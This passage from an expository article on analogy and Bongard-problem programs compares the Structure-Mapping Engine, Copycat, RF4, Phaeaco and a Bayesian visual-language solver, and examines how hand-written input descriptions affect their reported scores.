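SME's scores also agreed quite well with people's judgments over five sets of stories. In the first story of one set, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the second, a small country sells computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour makes the same kind of promise. In the third, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who shoots her anyway. SME scored the country story as a better analogy for the hawk story (22.4) than the eagle story (16.8), although the eagle looks more like a hawk. People also rated the true analogies as sounder. But a person had translated every story into predicates, and Falkenhainer and colleagues admit that a story's wording leaves a lot of freedom in how to do so.

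### Writing the atom another way

Hofstadter and two members of his research group centred their attack on that freedom. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that making sense of complex data at a conceptual level is fundamental to thinking, and that much of artificial intelligence skips this step by starting from hand-coded descriptions. They criticise, among other programs, BACON, which "discovered" Kepler's third law of planetary motion. As Morrison and Dietrich (1995) retell the argument in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, BACON was given exactly the data from which the law follows, while Kepler had to find out which data mattered. The critics call this "20-20 hindsight".

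The same criticism applies to Rutherford's analogy between the solar system and the atom. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the analogy, left out the moons, the comets and the distances between the planets, and kept mass, attraction and revolution, which the atom shares. The temperatures are the only irrelevant details. The writer also used the same names in both descriptions.

One can test how much the wording matters by rewriting the facts about the atom, keeping them all true, and applying the matching rules that Falkenhainer and colleagues published. The results below come from applying the rules by hand, not from running the program.

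| How the atom's facts read | What matches | What SME infers about the atom |
|---|---|---|
| As published | mass difference, attraction, revolution | the first two cause the third |
| HEAVIER(nucleus, electron) replaces the GREATER statement | attraction, revolution | the same cause, with the mass difference as a new fact |
| ATTRACTS(electron, nucleus) replaces ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) | mass difference and revolution in one mapping, attraction in a rival one | no usable explanation |
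| HEAVIER, PULLS and ORBITS replace all three | nothing | nothing |

Writing HEAVIER does little harm. SME loses one match but still pairs the sun with the nucleus. It also produces the redundant inference that the nucleus has more mass, because nothing in the program links HEAVIER to greater mass. This tolerance of a missing fact shows that SME contributes something beyond the hand-written descriptions.

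Writing that the electron attracts the nucleus, instead of that the nucleus attracts the electron, does much more damage, although both statements are true. The reversed fact pairs the sun with the electron, while the revolution pairs the sun with the nucleus, so SME cannot keep both pairings in one mapping. It also does not infer that the nucleus attracts the electron, because it discards any new statement that merely swaps the arguments of an existing one. The person writing the description can prevent this by declaring that the order of arguments doesn't matter for ATTRACTS, but that is one more decision they have to make.

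SME finds no analogy once three names are replaced with synonyms, because it compares only whether two names are the same. A reader would still see the analogy, because readers know that pulling is a kind of attracting.

Falkenhainer and colleagues tested how much those names contribute. They used a simpler analogy, in which heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube as water flows from a beaker to a vial, and let any statement match any other. The number of possible pairings rose from 14 to 74, and the number of mappings rose from 3 to 26. Four mappings tied for first place, and SME's output included the claim that the coffee's being liquid was greater than the ice cube's diameter. They conclude that a matcher needs some constraint on meaning and that identical names provide it. However, a person supplies those names when writing the descriptions.

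The layout of a description also affects how fast SME runs. Rewriting one problem with more structure cut SME's time on it from 53 minutes to 34 seconds. Falkenhainer and colleagues report this themselves, and they warn that a user might adjust the program for each new example and end up with a set of "wind-up toys".

Their precautions answer part of the critique. They kept the same matching rules for each kind of comparison and built up a standard vocabulary for all their experiments, so they would not write ATTRACTS for the sun and PULLS for the nucleus. They also tried SME on descriptions that other programs had generated for other purposes. In the water and heat example, SME produced fewer spurious readings from a simulation program's more complex descriptions than from many hand-written ones. This is their best evidence against tailoring, but it covers only a few physical cases, and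 the solar system was not one of them.

### The reply from SME's side

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) responded to the 1992 paper's broader claim that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking "even in principle". Hofstadter's group had concluded from this that nobody could defend SME by promising a separate module to write its descriptions. Forbus and colleagues accepted that building a description and comparing it with another affect each other, but denied that this makes them one process. The lungs and the heart also depend on each other, and physiologists have learned a lot by studying them separately.

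Their main example is PHINEAS, a program by Falkenhainer that uses SME as one of its parts. In one run, PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It found an earlier case in its memory, in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and SME matched the falling and rising temperatures to the falling and rising pressures. PHINEAS then used SME again to carry the explanation across, producing a new process resembling heat flow. Liquid flows along a path, and nothing in the description of the brick matched that path, so PHINEAS filled the gap using its general knowledge that an object in a liquid touches the liquid. It then simulated the new theory to see whether it accounted for the temperatures.

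PHINEAS is a good counterexample to the claim that a separate matcher must work on fixed descriptions, because the comparison led the program to extend its account of the brick. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about hand-coding, because people had already picked out the temperatures, described them as rising or falling, and supplied the program's physical theories.

The reply also discusses an experiment by Douglas Medin and colleagues that seems at first to favour the critics. People saw an ambiguous figure beside one of two others and were asked what the pair had in common. They said that both had three prongs when the other figure had three, and four when it had four. As with Linhares's triangle, the right description of one drawing depended on another drawing. Forbus and colleagues propose that vision first records only some bumps, that a comparison then suggests how many prongs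 to expect, and that vision goes back to check. This shows how separate modules could produce the effect, which is enough to answer an argument that they could not do so in principle, but it was still a conjecture about what people actually do.

Forbus and colleagues then made the same charge of hand-coding against Copycat, whose designers had chosen its concepts and the links between them. Burns (1995), reviewing the Hofstadter group's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, mentions a related potential criticism, that the designer of each program writes its codelets in advance. Mitchell's own book describes some parts of Copycat as building descriptions and others as comparing them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can separate the two.

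They illustrate Copycat's limits with an imaginary puzzle. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? They argue that SME could choose Mars, given the order of the letters and the planets' closeness to the sun, because it can match one ordered quantity to another. Copycat could do this only if its designers had already linked "closer to the sun" with "earlier in the alphabet". The example fairly demonstrates SME's greater range, but it also illustrates the critics' point, since SME can choose Mars only after somebody has decided that closeness to the sun is the relevant fact about the planets and has described it with the same relation as the alphabet.

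Forbus and colleagues have a stronger case about the size of the descriptions. Chalmers and colleagues had written that programs like SME use very small descriptions containing only the relevant information. Forbus and colleagues counted 88 relations in one PHINEAS problem, against 15 in Copycat's puzzle about ijk, and pointed out that SME's descriptions usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches. So the critics were wrong to suggest that SME doesn't choose among readings, though the count doesn't show who picked the 88 relations.

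### Whether the two sides were explaining the same thing

Morrison and Dietrich had already suggested in 1995 that the quarrel was a mistake. They describe Gentner's theory as a "horizontal" view of analogy, concerned with what comparisons in many subjects have in common once descriptions exist, and Hofstadter's as a "vertical" view, concerned with how concepts are built up from raw material in one small subject. They also separate understanding an analogy from producing one. Somebody who hears that an atom is like the solar system has to work out how, but Rutherford had to think of the solar system in the first place. Morrison and Dietrich see SME as a model of the hearer, so they think hand-written descriptions may be legitimate there. Chalmers and colleagues had written that SME was "said to discover" the analogy, and Forbus and colleagues later replied that they had never said it did.

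Desai's one-page *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* (1997) replied that the hearer has to choose facts too. Understanding "life is a journey" calls for a different description of life from "life is like a box of chocolates". In SME's own example, heat has to be described as an object that moves from the coffee to the ice cube, but in "coffee is like a drug" it would be an attribute of the coffee, which SME ought to ignore. A person can switch between these descriptions on hearing the sentence, whereas SME needs someone to have made the switch already.

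Desai's objection holds against the idea that SME models the whole of understanding, but not against the narrower claim of the 1989 paper. That paper divides analogy into finding a comparison, mapping it and evaluating it, and says that SME handles the mapping. SME has an explicit mapping procedure that works on many subjects, while Copycat has nothing comparable outside the alphabet. But a good score on hand-written input is evidence only about mapping. The same caution applies to RF4, which received Bongard problems as logical formulas.

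The Structure-Mapping Engine and Copycat are both hand-built, as Forbus and colleagues argue, but Copycat uses the same network of concepts for every puzzle. In the solar system example, a person wrote a description of the atom for one comparison, already knowing the intended result.

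## RF4 and Phaeaco, two programs for Bongard problems

The Structure-Mapping Engine dealt with topics such as heat and orbits, for which a person has to supply the facts. In a Bongard problem all the facts are in the drawings, so a program can try to find them itself. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano presented RF4 in 1993 and reported that it solved 41 of Bongard's hundred problems, working from drawings that people had already rewritten as logical statements. Phaeaco, which Harry Foundalis described in his 2006 dissertation, received only pixels and solved 15.

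### Hofstadter's 1979 design

Phaeaco follows a design that Hofstadter sketched in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hodges (2026) describes the design's stages in *Bongard Problems*. The program would first preprocess each box by describing it with a small vocabulary of terms such as "line segment", "curve" and "horizontal", and then with simple shapes such as "circle". Next it would look for relations among the parts, such as "to the right of" or "evenly spaced".

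It would also describe its own descriptions. This is useful for Bongard problem no. 56, where all the objects in a left-hand box have the same texture. The description of one box might be "filled, filled, filled" and that of the next "outlined, outlined". The rule is that each description repeats a single word, even though the two have no word in common.

Sameness detectors would signal when the descriptions of several boxes began to agree. Because a program can generate endless true but useless descriptions of a drawing, Hofstadter added two ways of leaving things out. Focusing limits a description to one part of the drawing, as in no. 37, where the solver has to compare a triangle with a circle and ignore some squares. Filtering limits a description to one kind of property, such as size in no. 22, where the shapes don't matter. A network of related concepts would let the program swap an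 idea that nearly fits for a neighbouring one, as Copycat's Slipnet later did.

These descriptions were all to remain tentative, so that an idea about the rule could change how the program described the boxes. Linhares traces this part of the design to HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding program in which guesses about words influenced how it interpreted sounds, and vice versa. In Hofstadter's design a person still has to choose the starting vocabulary, but the same vocabulary would serve every problem.

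### What RF4 received and how it searched

Saito and Nakano built RF4 as a general search algorithm and used Bongard problems as one of several tests. They did not propose a theory of human thought. RF4 has no preprocessing stage, and it outputs a formula that is true for the boxes on one side and false for those on the other.

In no. 38, each left-hand box contains a triangle that is larger than a circle, and on the right the circle is larger. Linhares quotes the formula that Saito and Nakano reported. In words, a box belongs on the left if it contains objects *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that *x*₁ is a polygon, *x*₂ is an oval and *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂. The facts for two of the boxes would look roughly like this, with invented sizes:

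```
Left-hand box            Right-hand box
shape(a) = polygon       shape(c) = polygon
shape(b) = oval          shape(d) = oval
size(a) = 40             size(c) = 15
size(b) = 15             size(d) = 40
```

RF4 searches depth-first, which means that it keeps extending one formula until the formula works or reaches a dead end, and only then goes back to try another. It has five rules for combining formulas and five criteria for discarding them. A simplified search on no. 38 shows why it has to combine conditions:

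| Condition on a box | Left boxes that meet it | Right boxes that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| It contains a polygon | 6 | 6 |
| It contains a polygon and an oval | 6 | 6 |
| One object is larger than another | 6 | 6 |
| It contains a polygon larger than an oval | 6 | 0 |

Neither the shape condition nor the size condition separates the two sides alone, but their combination does. When a left-hand box fails a condition, the program can also skip all of that condition's many longer versions, because adding a requirement can't make a failing box pass. For example, a box that fails "it contains a filled object" also fails "it contains a large filled object".

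Even so, each extra fact in the description makes the search bigger. With 30 possible conditions there are 4,060 ways to choose three of them, and with 100 there are 161,700. Saito and Nakano reported that RF4 needed only a few seconds per problem on a personal computer. The longer the descriptions were, the more impressive that speed is.

### How a description can contain the answer

Foundalis makes this point in an informal essay, *Critique of RF4* (2003). In no. 6, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, RF4's formula puts a figure on the left if it has three angles. Foundalis guesses that the input for one triangle was something like "polygon, outlined, three angles". He asks why it leaves out position, which is the answer to no. 8, or size, which is the answer to no. 2. Leaving out such facts solves part of the problem before RF4 starts.

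He arranges possible inputs on a scale. One end is the number 6, typed by a person into a "program" that stores Bongard's hundred answers in a table and prints the sixth. The input "three angles" makes a slightly fairer test, and "polygon, outlined, three angles" makes a fairer one still. The other end is a full list of coordinates, lengths, slopes and line thicknesses.

For a triangle, the full list is still manageable, but irregular outlines are harder. In no. 29, each box has a large irregular closed curve with small circles inside and outside it, and the rule depends on which group is larger. A person can write just "closed curve" without losing anything relevant. In no. 20, each box has an irregular closed curve with a neck and two dots, which lie on the same side of the neck in the left boxes and on different sides in the right boxes. As with the neck in no. 19, a short description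 either omits what the rule depends on or gives the answer away. The person could instead describe the curve as a long chain of tiny straight lines, but a search through logical formulas would then have to find the neck in that chain, and Foundalis thinks the formulas would be too long to handle.

His guess about the input may be unfair to RF4, though. Linhares reports that the users gave the program coordinates, outlines, textures and other properties for each line, circle or polygon, so the descriptions were probably richer than three facts. He also says that the published papers do not list the 41 solved problems or explain how the users described complicated curves. It matters a lot whether one vocabulary served all hundred problems, as Copycat's network serves all its puzzles, or whether somebody picked new terms for each. Without that information, the score of 41 shows that the search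 works once it has the right facts, but is little evidence of how hard those facts were to supply.

### Why one description per drawing is not enough

Linhares's objection would hold even if the person who wrote the facts were honest and thorough. Besides the triangle that has to become three lines, he points to crossings. In no. 85, lines continue through a crossing, but in no. 87 a crossing cuts them into separate segments. An X would therefore count as two lines in no. 85 and four in no. 87. The X alone doesn't determine which count is right, so the solver has to get the convention from the other boxes.

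Recording both numbers in the description would not be enough, because no short list of counts covers all the cases. Linhares makes this point about a similar proposal, that "threeness" is a property of every triangle, by noting that a triangle can also be cut into two pieces or some other number. He adds that a solver often has to see a thing as something else. No. 97 contains a triangle made of small circles and a circle made of small triangles. The small triangles are perfectly drawn, so the solver has to replace one good description with another, not clean up a noisy picture.

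Linhares's most extreme case is a problem he devised in which the same box appears on both sides. The neighbouring boxes suggest seeing it as one line segment on the left and as two on the right. A program that gives each drawing one fixed description cannot solve this problem, because no rule could be true of that description on the left and false of it on the right. He admits that this stretches the definition of a Bongard problem. By the usual standard it has no solution, since a valid rule has to sort every drawing one way or the other.

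RF4's input therefore limits its score, but the limit may be fairly high. If each box came with three alternative descriptions, testing one candidate rule would take at most 36 checks instead of 12, which is a small increase. The difficulty is keeping the descriptions consistent across boxes, because a program that may cut lines at the crossings in one box and not in the next can make many counts agree by accident.

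### Phaeaco on a single problem

Foundalis had already drawn diagrams of how concepts might connect when he found nearly the same figures on page 652 of Hofstadter's book. He joined Hofstadter's research group, and Phaeaco takes its codelets, spreading activation and dependence on chance from Copycat. It adds a route from pixels to concepts, which Bongard problem no. 2 illustrates well. Each box in that problem contains one figure, which is large in the boxes on the left and small in those on the right.

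Phaeaco starts by picking pixels at random from all twelve boxes, so that later steps can begin before it has read the whole image. It works out how deep each black pixel lies inside the figure by counting the black pixels in successively larger square rings around it, stopping after the first ring that contains a white one. If the eight pixels in the first ring are all black and the second ring has fifteen black pixels and one white, the pixel scores 8 + 15 = 23. The pixels that score higher than most of their neighbours form a thin skeleton of the figure.

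Phaeaco then fits straight lines to the skeleton pixels, or to the border pixels of a thick filled figure. Most of the early lines are wrong because they are based on only a few pixels. Each line has an activation that rises when new pixels fit it and otherwise fades, so the false lines disappear as more pixels arrive. The program may turn a chain of short lines that meet at wide angles into a curve, and it has built-in formulas for recognising circles and ellipses.

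The important quantity in no. 2 is area. Phaeaco divides a convex figure into triangles and adds up their areas. For a figure with dents, it scatters random points over a surrounding rectangle and estimates the area from the share that land inside the figure. In one run that Foundalis reports, the six figures on the left covered between 1,348 and 2,570 pixels, and the six on the right between 104 and 244.

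Phaeaco then merges the six boxes of each side into one "visual pattern", a summary that stores an average and a standard deviation for every feature. The left-hand areas have a mean of 2,008.5 and a standard deviation of 470, and the right-hand areas a mean of 151 and a standard deviation of 49. To judge whether two such averages really differ, the program uses Student's *t*, a standard statistic that divides the difference between the means by its expected random variation. For six figures on each side the usual formula gives

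*t* = (2,008.5 − 151) / √((470² + 49²) / 6) ≈ 1,857 / 193 ≈ 9.6.

A value above about 2.2 would be unusual if the figures on both sides had the same typical size. The figures' horizontal positions overlap heavily between the two sides, so a codelet that compares positions finds little difference. The codelet that compares areas finds a large difference and posts an urgent follow-up. Phaeaco now has a candidate rule about area.

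Phaeaco checks the rule by going through the twelve boxes again. Because a Bongard rule allows no exceptions, the smallest figure on the left has to be larger than the largest on the right, and a difference in averages isn't enough. Here 1,348 is well above 244, so Phaeaco prints its answer.

When this overall comparison finds nothing, Phaeaco goes back to single boxes, favoring those with simple contents. Codelets turn what they find there into new ideas. A triangle might suggest counting lines, and if that fails, counting things in general. The program keeps a list of failed ideas to avoid retesting them, and it stops when no new ideas appear.

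### Phaeaco's score and the students'

Foundalis also gave the problems to 31 students at Indiana University, none of whom was studying mathematics, computer science or a related subject. They worked for up to an hour, typed each rule in their own words and earned ten cents for every correct answer. Foundalis changed the order of the problems to limit the priming from Bongard's sequence, which had a large effect. In no. 36 a triangle is above a circle on the left and below it on the right, and 23 of 30 students solved it. No. 37 has the same rule, with squares added as a distraction. Bongard printed it directly after no. 36, but the students saw it 38 problems later, and only 3 of 25 solved it.

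Across all hundred problems, the students solved 1,495 of the 2,560 they faced (58 percent), or about 48 problems each. The later problems probably look easier than they are, because 17 students ran out of time and only the faster ones reached the end. Nobody solved nos. 28, 68, 73 or 82.

Foundalis ran Phaeaco a hundred times on each of the 15 problems it could solve. The times are averages for correct answers. Phaeaco's times depend on the speed of the computer, so they are useful only for comparing one problem with another.

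| No. | Left side / right side | Phaeaco solved | Students solved | Phaeaco's time | Students' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty / not empty | 100% | 100% | 7.0 s | 6.9 s |
| 3 | outlined / filled | 99% | 100% | 4.3 s | 7.9 s |
| 15 | closed / open | 99% | 87% | 7.6 s | 7.7 s |
| 85 | three lines / five lines | 94% | 90% | 11.5 s | 20.5 s |
| 11 | elongated / compact | 83% | 48% | 16.3 s | 23.7 s |
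| 23 | one figure / two figures | 83% | 97% | 8.5 s | 9.4 s |
| 2 | large / small | 82% | 100% | 11.2 s | 13.6 s |
| 6 | triangles / quadrilaterals | 70% | 84% | 4.4 s | 18.8 s |
| 39 | parallel lines / not parallel | 65% | 97% | 4.2 s | 12.4 s |
| 5 | straight sides / curves | 60% | 90% | 8.9 s | 11.0 s |
| 21 | a small figure present / absent | 34% | 65% | 16.6 s | 25.1 s |
| 8 | on the right / on the left | 23% | 77% | 8.2 s | 21.0 s |
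| 4 | convex / dented | 20% | 16% | 8.5 s | 17.6 s |
| 56 | same texture / mixed | 19% | 71% | 30.4 s | 14.0 s |
| 22 | similar sizes / mixed | 13% | 37% | 28.4 s | 23.9 s |

Foundalis describes Phaeaco as nearly as good as people on the problems it manages to solve. That is roughly right on average, with a success rate of 63 percent for Phaeaco and 77 percent for the students. But there are large gaps in both directions on individual problems, and the comparison covers only the problems on which the program does best. The count of 15 solved problems is also generous, because Phaeaco would solve between nine and ten on average in one pass through the hundred. The typical student solved 48 in an hour.

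Phaeaco has no built-in concept of a triangle, so it solves no. 6 by finding three sides or corners on the left and four on the right, as many people do. Of the 26 students who solved no. 6, only ten wrote "triangle", while thirteen wrote that the figures had three sides. Phaeaco also solved nos. 22 and 39 without any new code once Foundalis had extended it to handle no. 56. The rules for all three problems say that the objects in a box share some feature, whether texture, size or slope. This is good evidence that the program had a general concept rather than a solution specific to one problem, though Foundalis says it was the only case of its kind.

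Phaeaco's score on no. 21 depends heavily on how its answers are marked. Every left-hand box contains a small figure among others, and no right-hand box does. Phaeaco prints "object has small area" for the left and "object has large area" for the right, which reads like the answer to no. 2. Foundalis counts this as correct because the program represents the right rule internally and only words it poorly. A marker who saw just the printed words could reasonably have rejected it. In another 4 percent of the runs on no. 21, Phaeaco printed that every object on the right "has a fixed area". Foundalis first took this for a mistake, then realised that the right-hand figures are all about the same size.

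### What defeated Phaeaco

For the problems Phaeaco could not solve, Foundalis lists the missing abilities. They are not all hard for people:

| No. | Rule | What Phaeaco lacks | Students who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | tall figures / wide figures | a way to apply one procedure to every box | 27 of 30 |
| 28 | more filled circles / more outlined circles | a way to combine "filled" with "circle" | 0 of 21 |
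| 37 | triangle above circle / below it, plus squares | a way to ignore the squares | 3 of 25 |
| 46 | triangle covers circle / circle covers triangle | a way to complete a hidden shape | 15 of 26 |
| 71 | shapes nested two deep / one deep | a way to examine its own descriptions | 15 of 30 |
| 98 | triangles / quadrilaterals on a patterned background | a way to separate figure from background | 9 of 16 |

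The failure on no. 7 is the most telling, because nearly every student solved it. Some of its boxes contain a plain ellipse or rectangle, and others contain a complicated figure made of many lines. For the complicated figures, Phaeaco shrinks the image and finds that the blurred result is taller than it is wide. It describes the plain ellipse adequately as an ellipse, but to solve the problem it would have to go back and apply the shrinking procedure there too, so that all the boxes are described in the same way, and it cannot do this.

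The drawings on the left of no. 46 show only the part of the circle that the triangle leaves uncovered. People immediately see a circle behind a triangle, which Foundalis explains as a preference for the shortest description. "Triangle and circle" is shorter than any account of the arcs and corners on the page, but only for a solver that already knows both shapes and can continue a curve past the point where it stops.

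Foundalis maintains that these are gaps in the implementation, not flaws in the design. The free solutions to nos. 22 and 39 offer some support, but his other figures suggest that filling the gaps would be slow. He estimates that 44 percent of all Bongard problems depend on the value of one feature, which Phaeaco's statistics are good at finding, yet he lists only six such problems among its successes. In the others, the program presumably perceived the right feature poorly or not at all. In his account of his research, Foundalis says that he stopped the work over ethical worries, which he explained in January 2008, and that he does not provide the source code. Outsiders therefore can't rerun or extend Phaeaco, as they can Copycat.

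### Comparing 41 with 15

Part of the difference arises because Phaeaco has to read the boxes itself. A Bongard rule has to hold in all twelve boxes, so misreading one can make a program reject a correct rule. If a program reads each box correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads all twelve correctly only 0.9¹² ≈ 28 percent of the time. At 99 percent per box, the figure is 89 percent. Phaeaco reduces the problem by looking again at a box that disagrees with the others, but no. 56 still shows the effect. Foundalis found that the program came up with the right idea much more often than its score suggests, but then failed to confirm it in every box. RF4 can't fail this way because a person has read the boxes for it.

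Adding a new feature also takes far more work when the input is pixels. A person who writes facts for RF4 can type "spiral" as soon as a spiral appears, but Foundalis would have to write a routine that finds spirals in black dots, even in a bad scan.

Foundalis illustrates the trade-off with a graph that plots the number of solved problems against the degree of automation. The table of stored answers is in one corner, with a perfect score and no automation, and a human being is at the top in both. The graph is a sensible reminder not to rank programs by score alone, but nobody measured the degree of automation, so Foundalis placed RF4 and Phaeaco on that axis by his own judgment. Phaeaco also relied on human help. Foundalis chose its features knowing all hundred problems, and he made it compare textures early because he knew that people notice them quickly. This is still a real improvement,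 because the help went into the program once instead of into every drawing.

The two scores also define a solved problem differently. Saito and Nakano counted a problem as solved when RF4 found a satisfactory formula, while Phaeaco's 15 include no. 22, which it solved in 13 of 100 runs. Phaeaco solved only ten problems at least half the time.

The programs also reason differently. RF4 is built to combine conditions, and sometimes only a combination separates the two sides, as in no. 38. Phaeaco mostly compares one feature at a time, and Foundalis lists combining properties among the abilities it lacks. Phaeaco can recognise circles and measure areas, so perception may not be why no. 38 is missing from its list. Even with perfect vision, Phaeaco could have scored well below 41, so the gap between the two programs cannot be used to measure how much starting from pixels lowers the score. Measuring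 that would require running RF4's search on descriptions that Phaeaco had produced from the drawings and comparing the result with RF4's score on the hand-written ones.

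## Solvers that search a hand-built language of shapes and relations

In *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) built a solver that has the strengths of both RF4 and Phaeaco. It reads the drawings itself and combines conditions into a rule. The solver uses image-processing routines to turn each drawing into a set of figures with measured properties, then searches for a rule in a small formal language they designed for the purpose.

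### From a drawing to a rule

The first routine finds every connected patch of black pixels and treats it as one figure. Others recognise circles, triangles and rectangles, and measure properties of each figure such as position, size, orientation and elongation. Depeweg and colleagues made clean, high-resolution copies of the drawings for this step because they wanted to study reasoning rather than vision.

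A rule is then a sentence built from six kinds of choice:

| Kind of choice | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 | LEFT, RIGHT |
| Statement | 8 | ∃ ("there is"), # ("there are exactly"), > ("more than") |
| Set of figures | 17 | FIGURES, CIRCLES, SOLID(…), INSIDE(…), the union of two sets |
| Attribute | 10 | SIZE, XPOS, NCORNERS (number of corners), DISTANCE |
| Transformation | 2 | HULLS (a figure with its dents filled in), HOLES |
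| Number | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In Bongard problem no. 28, the left-hand boxes have more filled circles than outlined ones, which the language can express as

```
LEFT: >( SOLID(CIRCLES), OUTLINE(CIRCLES) )
```

To test this on a box, the program collects the circles, separates the filled ones from the outlined ones, and compares the two counts.

Some words, such as LARGE, depend on context. The program judges a figure's size against the figures in all twelve boxes, so the same circle can be large in one problem and small in another. This meets part of Linhares's demand that the description of a box should depend on the other boxes. But the program never uses the other boxes to decide how to divide a figure into parts, so it could not redescribe a triangle as three lines.

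### Scoring the rules

Many different rules fit any twelve drawings, and the program ranks them with Bayes' theorem:

*P*(*R* | *E*) ∝ *P*(*E* | *R*) × *P*(*R*).

Here *R* is a rule, *E* is the set of twelve examples, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *P*(*E* | *R*) counts as 1 if the rule fits the examples and 0 if it does not. The ranking among rules that fit therefore depends only on the prior, *P*(*R*), which is the probability of the rule before the program looks at any drawing.

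The prior depends on the choices that go into writing the rule. Suppose a rule needs a choice of some kind that has *k* options. If the rule has already made *n* choices of that kind, and *m* of them picked the same option, the new choice multiplies the prior by

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + *k*).

Each choice in a rule multiplies the rule's score by a factor less than 1, so long rules score lower than short ones. Repeating an earlier choice lowers the score less than making a new one. For example, a rule's second choice of a set of figures contributes a factor of 2/18 if it repeats the first and 1/18 if it doesn't.

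Bongard problem no. 6, which has triangles on the left and quadrilaterals on the right, is an example of the arithmetic. The shares in the last column come from the program's run on this problem. The program drew about 300,000 sample rules by repeatedly rewriting part of a rule and keeping or rejecting the change according to its score.

| Rule | Prior | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT: ∃(TRIANGLES) | 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/17 = 1/272 | 0.69 |
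| LEFT: #(1, TRIANGLES) | 1/272 × 1/4 = 1/1,088 | 0.17 |
| RIGHT: >(FIGURES, NCORNERS) | 1/272 × 1/10 = 1/2,720 | 0.07 |
| LEFT: ∃(GET(TRIANGLES, HULLS)) | 1/272 × 1/18 × 1/2 = 1/9,792 | 0.02 |

The shares match the priors almost exactly. "There is exactly one triangle" and "there is a triangle" are both true, but the first also requires a choice among four numbers, so it comes up a quarter as often. The last rule fills in the dents of a triangle before checking that the result exists, which changes nothing because a triangle has no dents.

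The best rule for the right-hand side is that its figures have more corners than those on the left. Because the language has no word for a quadrilateral, Depeweg and colleagues accept this rule as a reasonable substitute. A stricter grader might object that pentagons would also satisfy it.

### Examples chosen to teach

The rule "there is a triangle or a circle" also separates the triangles in problem no. 6 from the quadrilaterals, but no person would propose it, because the problem doesn't contain a circle.

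Depeweg and colleagues explain this by treating a Bongard problem as an act of communication. Bongard chose his examples to get a rule across, and if he had meant "triangles or circles" he would have drawn a circle somewhere. Linguists call this inference about a speaker's intentions pragmatic reasoning. The program adds it as a condition on *P*(*E* | *R*), which is 0 if the rule names a shape that none of the twelve drawings contains, or if it uses INSIDE or CONTAINS and no drawing has one figure inside another.

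This simple condition lets the program skip huge numbers of rules without testing them. Depeweg and colleagues say they could not get the system to work without it.

Standard learning methods assume that the examples are a random sample, and Depeweg and colleagues show that this assumption can lead to the wrong rule. They gave measured features of the drawings in no. 71, the problem about nested shapes, to a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree separated the two sides perfectly, but it used small accidental differences in the figures' perimeters, which have nothing to do with nesting. Bongard had deliberately varied the shapes and their number to steer the solver away from such rules.

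The program's condition covers only part of what a person infers from well-chosen examples. In no. 41, outlined circles lie on a straight line. The program gives "outlined figures on a line" and "outlined circles on a line" the same probability because the two rules involve the same number of choices. A person might reason that Bongard would have mixed in some squares if he had meant any figure. Depeweg and colleagues also tried to make the program learn a separate rule for what both sides have in common, such as "each box holds exactly one filled figure", but the shortest answers were too vague to help.

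### Thirty-nine problems out of a hundred

Depeweg and colleagues ran the program on 39 of Bongard's hundred problems. They left out three kinds of problems: those that needed advanced computer vision, as when one shape partly hides another; those that needed outside knowledge, such as the letters in no. 100; and those with no reasonable answer that the language could express. They don't say how many of the 61 they left out for each reason. They could have covered more problems by adding words to the language, but they tried to avoid words that would serve only one problem.

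They count 35 of the 39 as solved, meaning all three of them found the program's best rules reasonable. The journal version, *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints* (2024), describes this as "reasonable agreement" with Bongard's solutions. In the other four problems, the program found the intended rule but ranked an unintended one at least as high. For no. 27, on filled and outlined figures, it produced "more outlined figures than circles". For no. 48, its rule worked only because one measurement fell just past a threshold in the image processing.

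The count of 35 solved problems includes some generous decisions. In no. 47 the left-hand boxes show a triangle inside a circle. The program found that a triangle is inside something and that a circle contains something, but not that the circle contains the triangle. A box with a triangle in a square and another square in a circle would pass both tests but break Bongard's rule. Depeweg and colleagues say that their language can do no better, although by their own definition of INSIDE it could express the full rule as ∃(∩(TRIANGLES, INSIDE(CIRCLES))), where ∩ keeps the figures that belong to both sets. That rule is longer, so the prior gives it a lower probability. They published the results for every problem, so readers can judge for themselves.

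*Using Program Synthesis and Inductive Logic Programming to solve Bongard Problems* (Sonwane, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) wrongly credits the program with solving 42 problems, more than Depeweg and colleagues tried.

### What the vocabulary buys and where it stops

The best evidence for the approach is that the same words can be combined to solve different problems. Depeweg and colleagues' program solves no. 28, which neither Phaeaco nor any student who reached it solved, by combining the words for circles, filled figures and larger numbers, all of which are useful in other problems. It also solves nos. 7, 37 and 71, on which Phaeaco failed. It works from each problem's twelve drawings, with no training on similar puzzles, and gives its answer as a rule that a person can read and criticise.

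The 39 problems do not include nos. 5 and 85, though, and Phaeaco solved both. Those two depend on the lines that make up a figure, but the smallest unit in the formal language is a whole figure. The language also has no word for the neck in no. 19. The program can combine its words in new ways, but no combination can express a rule that depends on a part of the drawing the routines never measured.

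Adding words enlarges the search, as extra facts did for RF4, so a vocabulary large enough for all hundred problems would make each of them harder to search. Someone also has to choose the words. Depeweg and colleagues did so after studying Bongard's problems, and included SOLID and OUTLINE because those properties come up so often. They argue that adults already have such concepts when they first see a Bongard problem, so a model of problem solving may start with them. This is fair for "solid", but it doesn't help with concepts that the solver has to invent on the spot. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) replaces hand-built detectors with a vision-language model that describes the pictures.

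### Maksimov's program and its drawing operations

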